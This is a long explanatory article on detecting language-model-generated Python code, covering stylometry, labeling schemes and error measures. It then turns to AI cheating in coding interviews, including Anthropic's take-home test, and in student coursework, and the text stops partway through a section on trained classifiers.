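# Telling human-written Python from Python generated by a language model: the task and why it matters

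## What the question means and how answers are scored

Detecting machine-generated code means judging, from the text of a program, whether a person or a language model wrote it. A language model is a program trained on text and code that writes by predicting one token after another, where a token is a unit such as a keyword, a bracket or part of a name. Chatbots like ChatGPT and the assistants that finish lines of code inside an editor run on such models. Employers want to know who wrote interview answers, teachers want to know about homework, software maintainers about changes sent by strangers, and researchers about whole archives of public code. A detector is any method that takes code and returns a score or label for its origin.

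### How a language model writes Python

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) describes the procedure formally. The model takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text, stopping when it draws a special end token. After `for row in`, if the code already has a parameter named `rows`, the model will put nearly all its probability on `rows`. Where a new variable needs a name, the probability spreads over `total`, `result`, `s` and many others. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, while a higher "temperature" setting raises the chance of drawing unlikely ones. Unless decoding is greedy, the same request can produce a different program each time.

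To autocomplete code inside an existing file, a model also needs fill-in-the-middle training. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of code models, describes this as training in which the model receives the beginning and end of a function and learns to produce the missing part. Some code models, such as the diffusion model in *Stable-DiffCoder* (2026), do not work left to right, but token-by-token generation remains the dominant method.

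Most of the detection research is about Python, partly because it is often the first language taught in programming courses and a common choice in coding interviews. SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing contests, included one on machine-generated code in 2026. About 457,000 of that contest's 500,000 training samples are Python, and the rest are C++ and Java, according to *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026). A detector trained on that set has learned mostly from Python, even if its makers present it as a general code detector.

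### Copy detection and authorship attribution

Universities used software to check programming homework long before language models could do it. Moss, a free service that dates from 1994, compares submissions with one another and lists the pairs that share unusual amounts of code. *Winnowing* introduced the underlying technique, which reduces each document to a set of fingerprints so that even a small copied passage shows up. The service's page, Stanford's *A System for Detecting Software Similarity*, warns that a similarity score does not prove plagiarism and that a person must still look at the code. These checks require a second text to match against, but a program generated by a language model often has no original, and thirty students who send the same request may get thirty different programs.

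Authorship attribution relies on style rather than on overlap between programs. Krsul and Spafford (1996), in *Authorship Analysis*, illustrate the difference with a student who copies a program, writes new comments, renames the variables, reorders the functions and turns `for` loops into `while` loops. A copy detector should match the two programs, while style analysis should attribute them to different authors.

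The study of programming style as evidence of authorship, now called code stylometry, goes back to Oman and Cook's *Programming Style Authorship Analysis* (1989). They borrowed the idea from literary scholarship, where counts of peculiar words had helped settle disputes over authorship. Their program checked Pascal code for fifteen yes-or-no markers of layout, including comments with decorative borders, underscores in names, and several statements on one line. The markers distinguished the authors of eighteen short textbook programs, six people in all, surprisingly well. Krsul and Spafford thought the experiment was fundamentally flawed because textbook code often passes through automatic formatters, so the markers may have reflected the formatter's style, and because yes-or-no answers discard most of the information. They counted blank lines in almost 1,000 C files and found that the share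 clustered around 10%, so nearly everyone would get a "yes" for using blank lines. Their own measurements, taken from 88 programs by 29 people, identified the author 73% of the time, according to Mirza and Joy's review, *Style Analysis for Source Code Plagiarism Detection*.

*De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues, 2015) marked the field's maturing. It added features from the abstract syntax tree, the branching structure into which a parser turns a program, which stays the same when spacing and comments change. Given nine contest solutions from each of 1,600 C++ programmers, its classifier identified the right programmer about 93% of the time. Accuracy was lower on Python with tree features alone, at 88% among 23 programmers and 54% among 229. Random guessing among 229 would be right less than 0.5% of the time.

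These are strong results, but attribution is a different problem from detecting machine-generated code. An attribution classifier has samples from every candidate and picks the best match. A detector has to separate the code of all human programmers from that of all language models, including models released after the detector was built. Authorship verification, which tests only whether the claimed author wrote the code, is more similar to detection. In a test by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues, the classifier recognized the claimed author's own code every time, but it also credited that author with someone else's code in about 18% of tests. Verification also requires earlier work by the same person, which an interviewer seldom has.

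One rule from stylometry does carry over, which is that a fair test compares authors on the same tasks. If Alice writes the network code in a project and Bob writes the interface, a classifier can tell them apart without learning anything about style. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues therefore used contest entries in which everyone had solved the same problems. In *Is This You, LLM?*, Gurioli, Gabbrielli and Zacchiroli treat machine detection as a case of code stylometry and likewise include both a human and a machine solution for every task in their data.

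### Five routes to one function

The words "AI-generated" look clear until one applies them to a particular piece of code. Here is a function that averages some scores:

```python
def mean_score(rows):
    total = 0
    for row in rows:
        total += row["score"]
    return total / len(rows)
```

The label describes how the code was written, and the same five lines can be produced in several ways. A programmer can type all of them, or type the first two and accept the rest from an autocomplete tool. She can ask a chatbot for the function and paste the result unchanged, or delete an explanatory comment and a check for an empty list that came with it. She can also write a clumsier version, with an index and a counter, and have a model tidy it. When the finished text is the same, a detector given only that text cannot tell which way it was produced. At best, it can estimate which way more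 often leads to text like this.

The simplest labeling scheme has two classes: human-written code, which a person composed without a language model, and machine-generated code, whose text a language model produced. Yotkova and colleagues note that the two-class SemEval task contains only samples that are entirely human-written or entirely machine-generated, which leaves three of the five routes without a label. *CoDet-M4* (2025) added a third class for hybrid code. *Droid* (Orel, Paul and colleagues, 2025), a collection of over a million samples, explains the reason for such a class: "purely AI-generated code is rare", because developers usually start from their own code and ask a model to extend or change it. That explanation, from mid-2025, already sounds a little dated, as some open-source projects now have a category for contributions that an AI wrote outright and a person only checked.

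The most detailed common scheme now has four classes. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026), a test set of two million samples, uses the classes human, machine, hybrid and "adversarial", meaning machine code deliberately made human-like. One subtask of the *SemEval-2026 Task 13* contest uses the same four classes, according to the organizers' call posted by the Association for Computational Linguistics. Orel and colleagues created the human-like class in *Droid* by telling models in various ways to "write like a human" and by training models on 157,000 pairs of human and machine answers to prefer the human ones.

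Open-source projects have had to draw their own lines, because some require contributors to declare AI use. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of such policies, quotes two projects, kornia and picoclaw, that each define three levels. Applied to the five routes, the definitions give different answers:

| Route to the function | SemEval, two classes | AICD Bench, four classes | kornia | picoclaw |
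|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed by hand | human | human | human-written | mostly human-written |
| Autocompleted | no label | hybrid | AI-assisted | mostly human-written |
| Generated, then edited | no label | unclear | AI-assisted or AI-generated | mostly AI-generated |
| Handwritten, then rewritten by a model | no label | hybrid | AI-assisted | unclear |
| Fully generated | machine | machine, or adversarial if made to look human | AI-generated | fully AI-generated |

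Autocompletion counts as AI assistance at kornia, while picoclaw's lowest level covers both "suggestions" and no AI at all. The AICD Bench column has "unclear" because the benchmark defines hybrid code as human code that a model completed or rewrote. That excludes machine drafts that a person then edited, though editing a draft is surely one of the most common ways to use a chatbot. It makes more sense to define hybrid code as code that either a person or a model began and the other completed or rewrote.

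Even then, the hybrid class is very wide. To make hybrid samples for *Droid*, Orel and colleagues kept the first 10% to 85% of a human program's lines and had a model write the rest, cut a gap in the middle for a model to fill, or had a model rewrite the whole program. A hybrid program may therefore be mostly human-written or contain almost no human-written lines. A small difference in procedure can also separate hybrid code from machine-generated code. Much of the fully machine-generated code in *Droid* began with a human program. A model turned that program into step-by-step instructions, and a model then wrote new code from them. If the model writing the code had seen the original program, the result would count as hybrid.

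A teacher who wants to know whether a student can write a loop needs a definition of authorship based on where the code came from. A course that forbids all assistance will want to count hybrid code as machine code, but one that allows autocompletion will not. Some people would reject this way of classifying code altogether. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) treats the person who directs the work as the author, whatever fraction of the code an AI produced. The quality standard that the project follows requires someone other than the originator to verify the code, so there has to be an originator who can answer for it. This definition establishes who is responsible for the code, but not whether that person can write it unaided.

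### How much code gets one label

A label also has to apply to a specific unit of code. A single function or snippet is hard to classify because it is short. The example above is too short for the large collections *Droid* and AICD Bench, which include only samples of 6 to 300 lines.

Whole files are difficult to score because they can mix human and machine code. If a model wrote 20 lines of a 200-line file, a score for the file averages those 20 with 180 human ones. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) describes this dilution and a second problem: a model that fills a gap copies the naming and layout of the surrounding code, so each inserted line is weaker evidence than a line from a file the model wrote alone. One response is to label lines or blocks. Patterson, Wang and Faulkner (2026), in *HybridCodeAuthorship*, built a set of Python files with interleaved human and machine lines for this purpose.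 Programmers would also like such labels. Participants in the interviews behind *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026) had trouble telling generated code from their own in the same file.

Teachers and employers usually judge a whole submission, which may contain several files. They need a rule for submissions in which a model wrote one function in ten, and a detector's score does not provide that rule.

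Software projects record changes in sets called commits, and there is sometimes evidence outside the code of who wrote a commit. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) identifies AI-authored commits from account names, e-mail addresses, author names and the "Co-authored-by" lines that some coding tools add to the commit message. A "Co-authored-by" line shows that a tool took part but not which lines of code it wrote, and its absence is very weak evidence that no tool was used. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, study commits that have no such identifying marks.

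### The error measures

Suppose somebody has settled the definition and the unit and runs a detector on 1,000 pieces of code of known origin. The counts are invented:

| | Flagged as machine | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-generated | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Human-written | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The *true-positive rate* is the share of machine-generated samples that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of human-written samples that it wrongly flags: 45 of 900, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of flagged samples that really are machine-generated. That is 80 of 125, or 64%, so more than a third of the flags fall on human work even though the detector flags only one human sample in twenty. The *base rate* is the share of machine-generated code among everything being checked, here 10%. Writing *b* for the base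 rate, the four fit together as

precision = (true-positive rate × *b*) / (true-positive rate × *b* + false-positive rate × (1 − *b*)).

Precision therefore depends on the population being checked as well as on the detector. At a base rate of 1%, the same detector's precision would drop to about 14%.

There is no row for hybrid code. Evaluators must either leave it out, as the two-class SemEval task does, or count it in one of the two rows, and their choice affects the error rates.

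Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 93.5% in the table. It can mislead when one class is much larger than the other. Here, a detector that always answered "human" would still get 90%. Researchers therefore often report *macro-F1*. For each class, F1 combines precision (P) and the share of that class found (R) as 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both are high. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the classes' F1 scores. In the table, F1 is 0.71 for the machine class and 0.96 for the human class, so macro-F1 is 0.84. The always-human detector has a macro-F1 of 0.47.

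This happened to a model that Chauhan and Nur (2026) trained to name which of ten model families, if any, had produced a sample. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* reports 88.4% accuracy on this subtask, with a macro-F1 of 0.086. Human code made up 88.4% of the data, so answering "human" every time would give the same accuracy. It would also give an F1 of about 0.94 for the human class and zero for the other ten, which averages to 0.085, so the model had learned next to nothing about the families.

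Most detectors produce a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a sample is flagged. Yotkova and colleagues used one rule that flags a sample if more than 30% of its lines look like ordinary prose. At that threshold, the rule wrongly flagged about 0.1% of the human code in their data and caught only about 10% of the machine code. A lower threshold would flag more machine code but also more human code.

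*ROC AUC* avoids the choice of threshold by covering all of them. It is the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and it equals the chance that the detector scores a random machine-generated sample above a random human-written one. Suppose two machine samples score 0.9 and 0.5, and three human samples score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The machine sample scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. The base rate does not affect AUC, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it cannot be used to tell how many innocent people a given threshold would flag.

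Each of these figures depends on both the detector and the code it was tested on. Chauhan and Nur's two-class detector had a macro-F1 of 0.993 on the contest's validation samples and 0.845 on its test samples, which included programming languages and kinds of software absent from the training data.

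## Job interviews and take-home tests

Employers use the code from a coding test only as evidence of how the candidate would do in a job that mostly consists of other work. Software Engineering Daily's *The Technical Interview Is Broken* (2026) describes classic puzzles, such as reversing a linked list, as a proxy for job performance, since few engineers do anything like them from day to day. Rieseberg (2026), in *Hunger beats tenure*, writes that the traditional coding interview used to be "a weak but useful predictor" of success on his teams at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

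General research on hiring gives more support to tests that resemble the job. Romaniuk (2026), in *Yesterday's Interviews for Today's Engineers*, cites a well-known analysis that ranked work samples among the best predictors of job performance, along with structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and scoring. Later researchers found a statistical overcorrection in the older figures and revised them substantially, though structured interviews still rank highly. Live coding also distorts results, because being watched raises stress and lowers performance.

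Interviewers infer that a candidate who worked out the code in an answer could work out similar code on the job. Undisclosed use of a model undermines this inference because the candidate may not have worked out the code. Romaniuk points out that in a remote interview, a model can supply code or an explanation so quickly that a correct answer may not show who did the reasoning. Memorized answers and help from friends are much older problems, but a model is available to everyone at any hour.

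Much of the harm comes from candidates hiding their use of a model. An employer could still compare scores if it knew that every candidate had used the same model, or that none had. But when some candidates obey a ban and others ignore it, the ranking partly reflects who was willing to break the rule.

### What the employer gets to see

In a timed online test, the candidate solves short problems alone in a browser while software checks the answers. The employer receives a few small functions, the test results and the time taken. Some platforms also record behavior. CoderPad's chief executive told Lerner (2025), in *How is AI changing interview processes?*, that its editor, which many companies use for technical interviews, now monitors by default for pasted text and for candidates leaving the browser tab. A paste does not show who wrote the code, since a candidate may have copied her own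 from another editor.

A live video interview can produce even less code. Hello Interview, a preparation service, describes Anthropic's live screen as about an hour of practical work with an engineer in a browser-based editor, often in Python. One new graduate who interviewed at Google had to work out how many lines a string would fill at a given width, according to Exponent's *Google's AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026). On the simplest reading, this is a complete solution:

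```python
def line_count(text, width):
    return (len(text) + width - 1) // width
```

If lines may break only between words, the function grows to around ten lines. The interviewer had pasted in the question without comment to see whether the candidate would ask which version she wanted. A two-line answer is too short even for the large detection datasets, whose shortest samples have six lines, and short standard solutions leave a writer few choices anyway. But the interviewer can also watch the code appear, hear the candidate explain it and ask about any line.

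Candidates produce the most code in a take-home project, where they work for hours in their own editor with nobody watching. Hume counts this as an advantage in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* because real work is like that. The employer gets whole files, and sometimes an edit history or a follow-up conversation. Some of the text may be starter code that the employer supplied, which anyone judging authorship has to set aside first.

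### How common cheating is

The most precise figure comes from a company that sells cheating detection. *State of AI Interview Cheating in 2026* (Vijayvergiya, 2026) covers 19,368 interviews that an AI conducted on the Fabric platform between July 2025 and January 2026. Fabric's software flagged 38.5% of the candidates overall, 48% of those in technical roles and 12% of those in sales. Nobody independently established which candidates had cheated. The software combines signals such as gaze, response timing and language into a probability of cheating. It flags anyone above 40%, so the flagged group can include candidates whose estimated probability of cheating is below 50%.

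How many flagged candidates really cheated depends on the false-positive rate, which Fabric does not give. It does claim to detect 85% of cheating. If *p* is the true share of cheaters, then

share flagged = 0.85 × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*).

If there were no false positives, a flag rate of 38.5% would mean that about 45% cheated. The true share would be 38% at a false-positive rate of 10%, 28% at 20%, and 15% at 30%.

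The sales figure offers some support for Fabric. If the tool flags only 12% of sales candidates, its false-positive rate among them can hardly be above 12%. If the same limit holds in technical interviews, about half of the technical candidates cheated. However, people coding fall silent for long stretches and keep reading the screen, so a tool that scores gaze and timing may well wrongly flag more of them. Vijayvergiya also states that take-home tests have more cheating than live interviews, but gives no numbers, and Fabric sells live interviews.

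Employer surveys produce higher percentages because they measure the share of employers that encounter misconduct. The Institute of Student Employers, a British association of companies that recruit graduates and school leavers, reported in October 2026 that 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct in their selection process, up from 85% in 2025 and 78% in 2024 (ISE, 2026). A single suspected case is enough to put an employer in the 92%, and the figure covers graduate hiring of every kind, not only programming jobs. *Early careers recruitment in 2025* (Isherwood, 2025) reports that the previous year's survey covered 155 employers with over 1.8 million applications, or roughly 11,600 each. Only 15% of those employers said they encountered cheating frequently.

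Tech Times UK's *'It's Like an Autocue'* (2026) relays a breakdown of the 2026 results reported by The Guardian, in which 66% of respondents had at least one case of a graduate misusing AI in an interview and 47% reported AI use in online assessments.

Lerner's survey is closer to programming. She runs interviewing.io, a site for practice interviews, and received 67 responses from interviewers, 52 of them at the largest technology companies. Of the interviewers at those companies, 81% suspected candidates of cheating with AI, while about a third had caught someone. The gap between these figures is a fair measure of how hard suspicions are to confirm. *The Pulse #146* (Orosz, 2025) gives nearly identical numbers, but they come from the same survey and so do not confirm its findings.

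Candidates report much less. Isherwood cites a 2025 survey by the careers service Prospects in which one in ten students said they had used AI to complete online tests or during interviews. Some of that use may have been within the rules, but people tend to under-report cheating, and the share has probably risen since. A press release on ace.media for a 2026 report on talent assessments also describes the fear of AI cheating as out of proportion, and the cheating itself as far less common than people assume.

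None of these sources gives a reliable estimate of the share of people who cheat in coding interviews. One in ten is a reasonable low guess, and Fabric's figures are better treated as a high one. An employer needs to know the share to judge how often a detector's flags are wrong. With the detector in the first section's example, about one flag in three would be wrong if a tenth of the code were machine-generated (64% precision), but only about one in eleven if the share were 38.5% (91% precision).

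### Anthropic's take-home test

In late 2023 Anthropic needed more performance engineers, who make programs run faster on specialized chips, and had more promising applicants than it could interview. Hume spent two weeks designing a take-home test. In it, a Python program simulates an invented chip. Candidates receive working but slow code for the chip and rewrite it to finish in fewer clock cycles, the chip's smallest steps of time. Hume originally gave candidates four hours and explicitly allowed AI tools, because the engineers would have these tools on the job and a long problem seemed too hard for a model to finish alone.

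Over 1,000 people have taken the test, and dozens of them now work at Anthropic. Early on, the scores seemed to predict how well people would do on the job. The person with by far the best result in the first batch was hired and soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. But this is only one case, and Anthropic could not observe how the people it turned down would have done.

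By May 2025, Hume estimates, more than half of the candidates would have scored better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An early version of Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every human result within the four-hour limit. Hume used that model to find where it began to struggle, and started the second version of the test from that point. The second version had a two-hour limit and rewarded clever insights more than volume of code.

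The take-home test lasted several months before Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour. The model then stopped, having concluded that memory speed allowed no further gains. Most human candidates had concluded the same. When Hume told the model what cycle count was possible, it found the necessary trick, and its result after two hours matched the best human performance in that amount of time.

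Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume did not want to, because a ban would be hard to enforce and because people at Anthropic still did valuable work alongside the models, so a test ought to be able to show that ability. Others proposed requiring candidates to do better than Claude does alone. But people spend about half of the two hours understanding the problem, and Hume feared that the best strategy would be to watch the model work.

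Hume first tried a different problem, based on one of the trickiest optimizations in his own work, and Opus 4.5 solved that too. Engineers on many platforms had struggled with similar problems, so the model had probably seen plenty of material about them. The third version of the test therefore consists of odd puzzles in a tiny, heavily restricted instruction set, where the shortest program wins. Hume tried one puzzle on Opus 4.5, and it failed. According to Hume, early scores fit the quality of candidates' past work, but the test no longer resembles the job the way the original did. His account dates from January 2026, so Opus 4.5's failure is weak evidence about how models of late 2026 would do.

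Hume writes that Anthropic could no longer "distinguish between the output of our top candidates and our most capable model". The comparison was between scores, and Hume does not describe anyone trying to tell from the text who had written which program. Two programs that both finish in 1,790 cycles, about what Opus 4.5 and the best human reached in two hours, could differ in every line. There was little reason to check authorship, since candidates were free to use Claude. The person who set the human record had relied heavily on Claude 4, so even that solution was probably hybrid code.

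The case shows that a test can stop working even when nobody cheats. Once the model matches the best applicants, a high score no longer identifies a strong engineer, even if every candidate declares how they used the model. When people had unlimited time, their fastest solution still beat anything Claude had produced, even after many hours of computation. But few applicants can spend unlimited time on a job application.

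### How employers respond

Many employers still forbid AI and try to catch candidates who use it. The best argument for this is that some skills matter because a tool can hide their absence. Mahmoud, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Four Years of GenAI*, surveyed 24 hiring professionals, one of whom argued that people without the basic skills cannot build good software even with AI. An unenforced ban also puts the candidates who obey it at a disadvantage. Fidelity's *AI Guidelines for Candidates* forbid AI in assessments and interviews unless the company says otherwise, and warn of disqualification. Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025) sets the same default for take-home tests and live interviews, though Hume's test is an exception.

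By 2025, Meta had the strictest enforcement. One of Lerner's respondents said that Meta's interviewers must record whether they suspect cheating and explain why, and that candidates in most interviews must share their whole screen and turn off background blur. Few other large companies had done anything similar. Only 11% of the big-company interviewers in the survey said their employer used detection software, and all but one of those worked at Meta.

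The evidence behind a rejection is often weak. Chris Morrow, who runs a recruitment agency in Manchester, told Tech Times UK that the agency tends to end an interview when it detects AI use, and listed delays, filler phrases and very formal language as signs. Nervous candidates show all of these signs too. In the survey by Mahmoud and colleagues, only 27% of respondents were very or extremely confident that their interviews could separate genuine skill from AI-assisted work, and one described having a hunch that is "hard to prove".

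Employers worry about false alarms too. In a survey by the recruitment-software company Greenhouse, 89% of British and Irish employers believed they had turned away real candidates whose applications seemed fake or AI-generated (Kitson, 2026, *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications*). The survey covered written applications, not code, and recorded employers' beliefs rather than confirmed errors, but the same mistake is possible in a coding round.

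When a solution looks like a model's work, some interviewers, including one at Meta who spoke to Lerner, only ask the candidate more questions about it. In all these accounts, interviewers rely on the candidate's behavior or their own impressions, and none of them uses a detector for finished Python.

Bringing candidates into the office avoids most of this, because an employer can exclude outside help without judging the style of the code or accusing anyone. Orosz reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave a similar reason for in-person interviews in June 2025, saying the company wanted to make sure that "the fundamentals are there". According to Lerner, Google had finished a pilot at its largest engineering sites by October 2025 and planned to extend it quickly to all software engineering roles. Candidates would have two virtual interviews, followed by three or four in person.

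However, travel and meeting rooms cost money, and Orosz expects even companies that favor in-person rounds to keep their first screening remote. Meta tried on-site interviews again, and one of its interviewers called the attempt "a total failure". Press reports in 2025 also named Cisco and McKinsey among the companies returning to in-person rounds. McKinsey still seems to hold some rounds remotely, since its German careers site requires candidates in virtual interviews to take part alone, with one screen and no outside apps. It is unclear whether Cisco has kept its in-person rounds.

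The wider trend continued into late 2026. TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026) cites an October survey of 1,500 employers by the job site ZipRecruiter. In the information sector, 62.5% required a formal skills test when people first applied, and around 70% had moved such tests to in-person or proctored sessions to stop applicants from using AI. Proctors can supervise over video, so the share testing in person may be below 70%.

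Other companies allow AI and grade how candidates use it, which makes the test more like the job. One of Mahmoud and colleagues' respondents, whose company requires AI tools at work, said "It would be weird to forbid them". Allowing AI also removes the incentive to hide its use, at least in that round. Farhan Thawar, head of engineering at the online-shop company Shopify, told Orosz that candidates who use an assistant usually beat those who do not. Thawar still wants candidates to read the code, and has watched people prompt repeatedly for a fix that only required changing one character.

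Meta began rolling out an AI-enabled interview round in October 2025. Exponent describes a 60-minute session in which candidates fix bugs in a program of several files, add to it and then make it faster. The AI assistant answers in a chat panel but cannot edit the files, so candidates have to add any code it writes themselves. Interviewers grade problem solving, code quality, verification and communication. Since June 2025, Canva, a design-software company, has expected candidates for many engineering roles to use AI. *A proposal* (2026), an essay on hiring junior engineers, cited both companies' rounds as current examples in November 2026.

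Google piloted its version in 2026 for junior and mid-level roles on some US teams. Candidates read, debug and improve existing code with Google's own model, Gemini, and interviewers judge how well they prompt it and check its output. Google planned to expand the format if the pilot went well. The company has therefore been moving toward both in-person and AI-assisted interviews, which are compatible because a candidate can use an approved assistant in a supervised room.

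Three quarters of Lerner's respondents thought that AI assistance lets weaker candidates pass. CoderPad's chief executive disagreed, saying that the tasks also get larger and that candidates may have to add a feature to a program of 1,000 to 2,000 lines, which they could hardly do in the time allowed without AI. Such a round resembles the job, which is a good reason to expect it to predict performance, but the format is too new for there to be much evidence.

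Opinion remains divided on whether candidates should be allowed to use AI. Half of the 24 respondents in Mahmoud and colleagues' survey let candidates use it in technical interviews. Demir (2026), in *Coding Interviews Should Evaluate AI Collaboration*, cites CoderPad's 2026 survey, in which 34% of hiring leaders said they did not allow AI in interviews and assessments, but warns that a vendor's survey is not a precise measure of the industry. Many employers also mix the rules, so pasting in an AI-generated function can be good practice in one round and grounds for rejection in the next. Meta kept one traditional coding round without AI alongside the new round that allows it. SonarSource, which makes code-checking tools, permits AI but may set one very simple problem without it, to see whether candidates can do basic coding on their own.

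Rieseberg has dropped the coding interview. In October 2026 he wrote that a small programming challenge had become as pointless as a quiz on assembly language, since Claude is now better at both. TechSpot notes that the change applies only to his team, and applicants elsewhere at Anthropic will probably still face a coding round. He has not settled on a replacement. For now he looks through résumés and portfolios for small prototypes that show taste and principled thinking, and he has asked other managers for better ideas.

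## Student assignments and programming contests

Students learn to program largely by writing programs, so teachers cannot give up programming exercises as easily as employers can replace coding tests with other evidence of ability. Chen, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Plagiarism in the Age of Generative AI*, cite a large body of research showing that people learn better when they repeatedly recall material from memory, with breaks in between, and get feedback. A student who pastes in a model's answer skips the recall, even if she reads the answer and understands it.

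Teachers also use homework to see who needs help. For *To Police or to Guide* (2026), Gu, Santo and colleagues interviewed 13 computing instructors at nine US institutions. One said that students who finished the homework used to do well on exams, but that there was now "no reasonable way to know" whether they had struggled through it themselves. Another had students who got full marks on assignments and 10% on a test. Several thought students were also misjudging their own ability, because being able to follow generated code feels much like being able to write it.

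### How many students use models

Estimates of students' AI use vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) cites a finding that at least 75% of second-year computing students use AI for homework help, which may include help that their courses allow. Delphino's *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) reports an anonymous survey about forbidden use in an online master's class of about 120 students at Georgia Tech. Of the 49 who gave valid answers, 28% admitted to it.

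In *LLM-Based Explainable Detection of LLM-Generated Code in Python Programming Courses*, Baek, Yamazaki and colleagues (2026) ran their detector on past coursework and found that the flagged share rose from nearly 0% in 2022 to over 40% in 2024. In *Detecting AI Generated Code in Introductory Programming Courses*, Ramachandra, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) report that staff in their own course cited 10–15% of about 350 students for copying directly from models. Staff cited only the cases they noticed and chose to pursue, so the true share was probably higher.

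The most detailed figures come from a large C course at Purdue University, which the same instructor taught in six spring terms. *Argus* (Racovan, May and colleagues, 2026) describes software that scores each student's homework for C features the course had not taught and for style that departs from the course's conventions. The software also checks the saved history of the work for signs such as 30 or more new lines appearing at 15 or more lines a minute. In spring 2026, three staff members separately reviewed the students with the highest scores from the software, then agreed on each case. They concluded that 267 of the 584 students who took the first midterm exam, or 45.7%, had used a model.

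Nobody independently confirmed those judgments, although the reviewers say they gave students every benefit of the doubt. The older terms offer a partial check, because students in 2020 and spring 2022 did not yet have ChatGPT:

| Spring term | Average Argus score | Correlation with exam results |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1.1 | 0.16 |
| 2022 | 0.5 | near zero |
| 2023 | 2.0 | near zero |
| 2024 | 1.8 | −0.24 |
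| 2025 | 4.2 | −0.45 |
| 2026 | 11.9 | −0.54 |

The software found little in the early terms, as it should have. A low average does not rule out high scores for a few honest students.

### Exam results

The last column of the table runs from −1 to 1, and a negative number means that students with higher Argus scores tended to do worse in supervised exams. In 2026, flagged students averaged 61.9% across three exams, while the others averaged 73.5%. Students with one flagged assignment averaged 69.4%, those with five flagged assignments 59.0%, and those with eight or more 54.4%.

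These figures do not show that the models caused the poor results. Struggling students have more reason to use a model and might have done badly anyway. Chen and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by taking earlier performance into account. They studied 983 students in an introductory Python course for non-technical majors, in the autumn of 2022 and the spring of 2023, just as ChatGPT was becoming popular. They marked homework answers that showed signs of copying and fitted the equation

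final exam = α + β × first exam − γ × share of homework answers marked.

Here α is a constant, β is the weight given to the first exam, and γ is the number of points lost by a student whose answers were all marked. The first exam took place before most of the copying. The estimate for γ was 47 in the autumn and 36 in the spring, so a student with a quarter of her answers marked would score 9 to 12 points lower than one with the same first exam score and no marked answers.

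The difference between the two terms was not statistically significant, so copying from ChatGPT may have been about as harmful as copying from homework sites such as Chegg. Chen and colleagues believe they missed some copied answers, which would make γ too high. A first exam also cannot account for a student who later loses interest or runs out of time.

Other studies found no harm. *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI* (2025) cites a controlled study of ChatGPT in introductory programming that found no significant difference in learning outcomes between groups. With only 56 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) describes an introductory course that began allowing AI in autumn 2025. Students pasted in a larger share of their code than the year before, but exam scores did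 not change significantly. The course had also begun requiring students to explain their code in interviews, which may have kept them from submitting work they did not understand. On this evidence, heavy use of a model in place of practice probably reduces learning, but the size of the effect is unclear.

### Why copy detectors miss generated answers

Generated answers often lack the matches that Moss looks for. *Whodunit* (Idialu, Mathews and colleagues, 2024) cites an early test on data science assignments in which the closest match between a student's solution and one from the coding assistant Copilot was 36%, well below the level that suggests copying. In a Purdue class in spring 2026, Moss flagged only two or three suspicious pairs per assignment, though staff believed nearly half the students had used a model.

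In *The Clash of Codes*, Zuzarte-Reis, Tajdini and Verano Merino (2026) compared 1,614 submissions from 2022 and 2024 to the same three assignments in an introductory Python course at a Dutch university. They used the copy detector JPlag to find each submission's closest match in the class. On the second assignment, 61.42% of submissions had a perfect match in 2022, but only 1.31% did in 2024. Students may have stopped copying from classmates and started asking chatbots, but Zuzarte-Reis and colleagues had no record of who used which tools and make no causal claim.

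On the third assignment, by contrast, the typical similarity between a student's submission and the closest classmate's rose from 0.42 to 0.69, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Perhaps many students got similar solutions from the same few models. A copy detector may flag this kind of resemblance, but it cannot determine whether two students worked together or asked the same chatbot.

A teacher could instead generate some answers with a language model and compare students' code with them. Zuzarte-Reis and colleagues did this for 2024 with solutions from ChatGPT and Gemini. The median similarity was 0.64 on the first assignment, but the task was so simple that students working alone would often write similar code. On the second it was only 0.19, which does not rule out that students used a model, since it could have given them a different solution.

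### Detectors trained on student and contest code

Researchers therefore turned to classifiers, programs that learn from labeled examples of human and generated code. Early results looked very good. *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Code in a CS1 Course* (Hoq, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared 3,162 correct student programs for ten beginners' problems in Java with 300 ChatGPT solutions to each problem. Four classifiers were right 90% to 95% of the time. ChatGPT tended to use Java's one-line conditional expression where students nested `if` and `else` statements, and a few informal attempts to make it write like a novice did not remove the difference.

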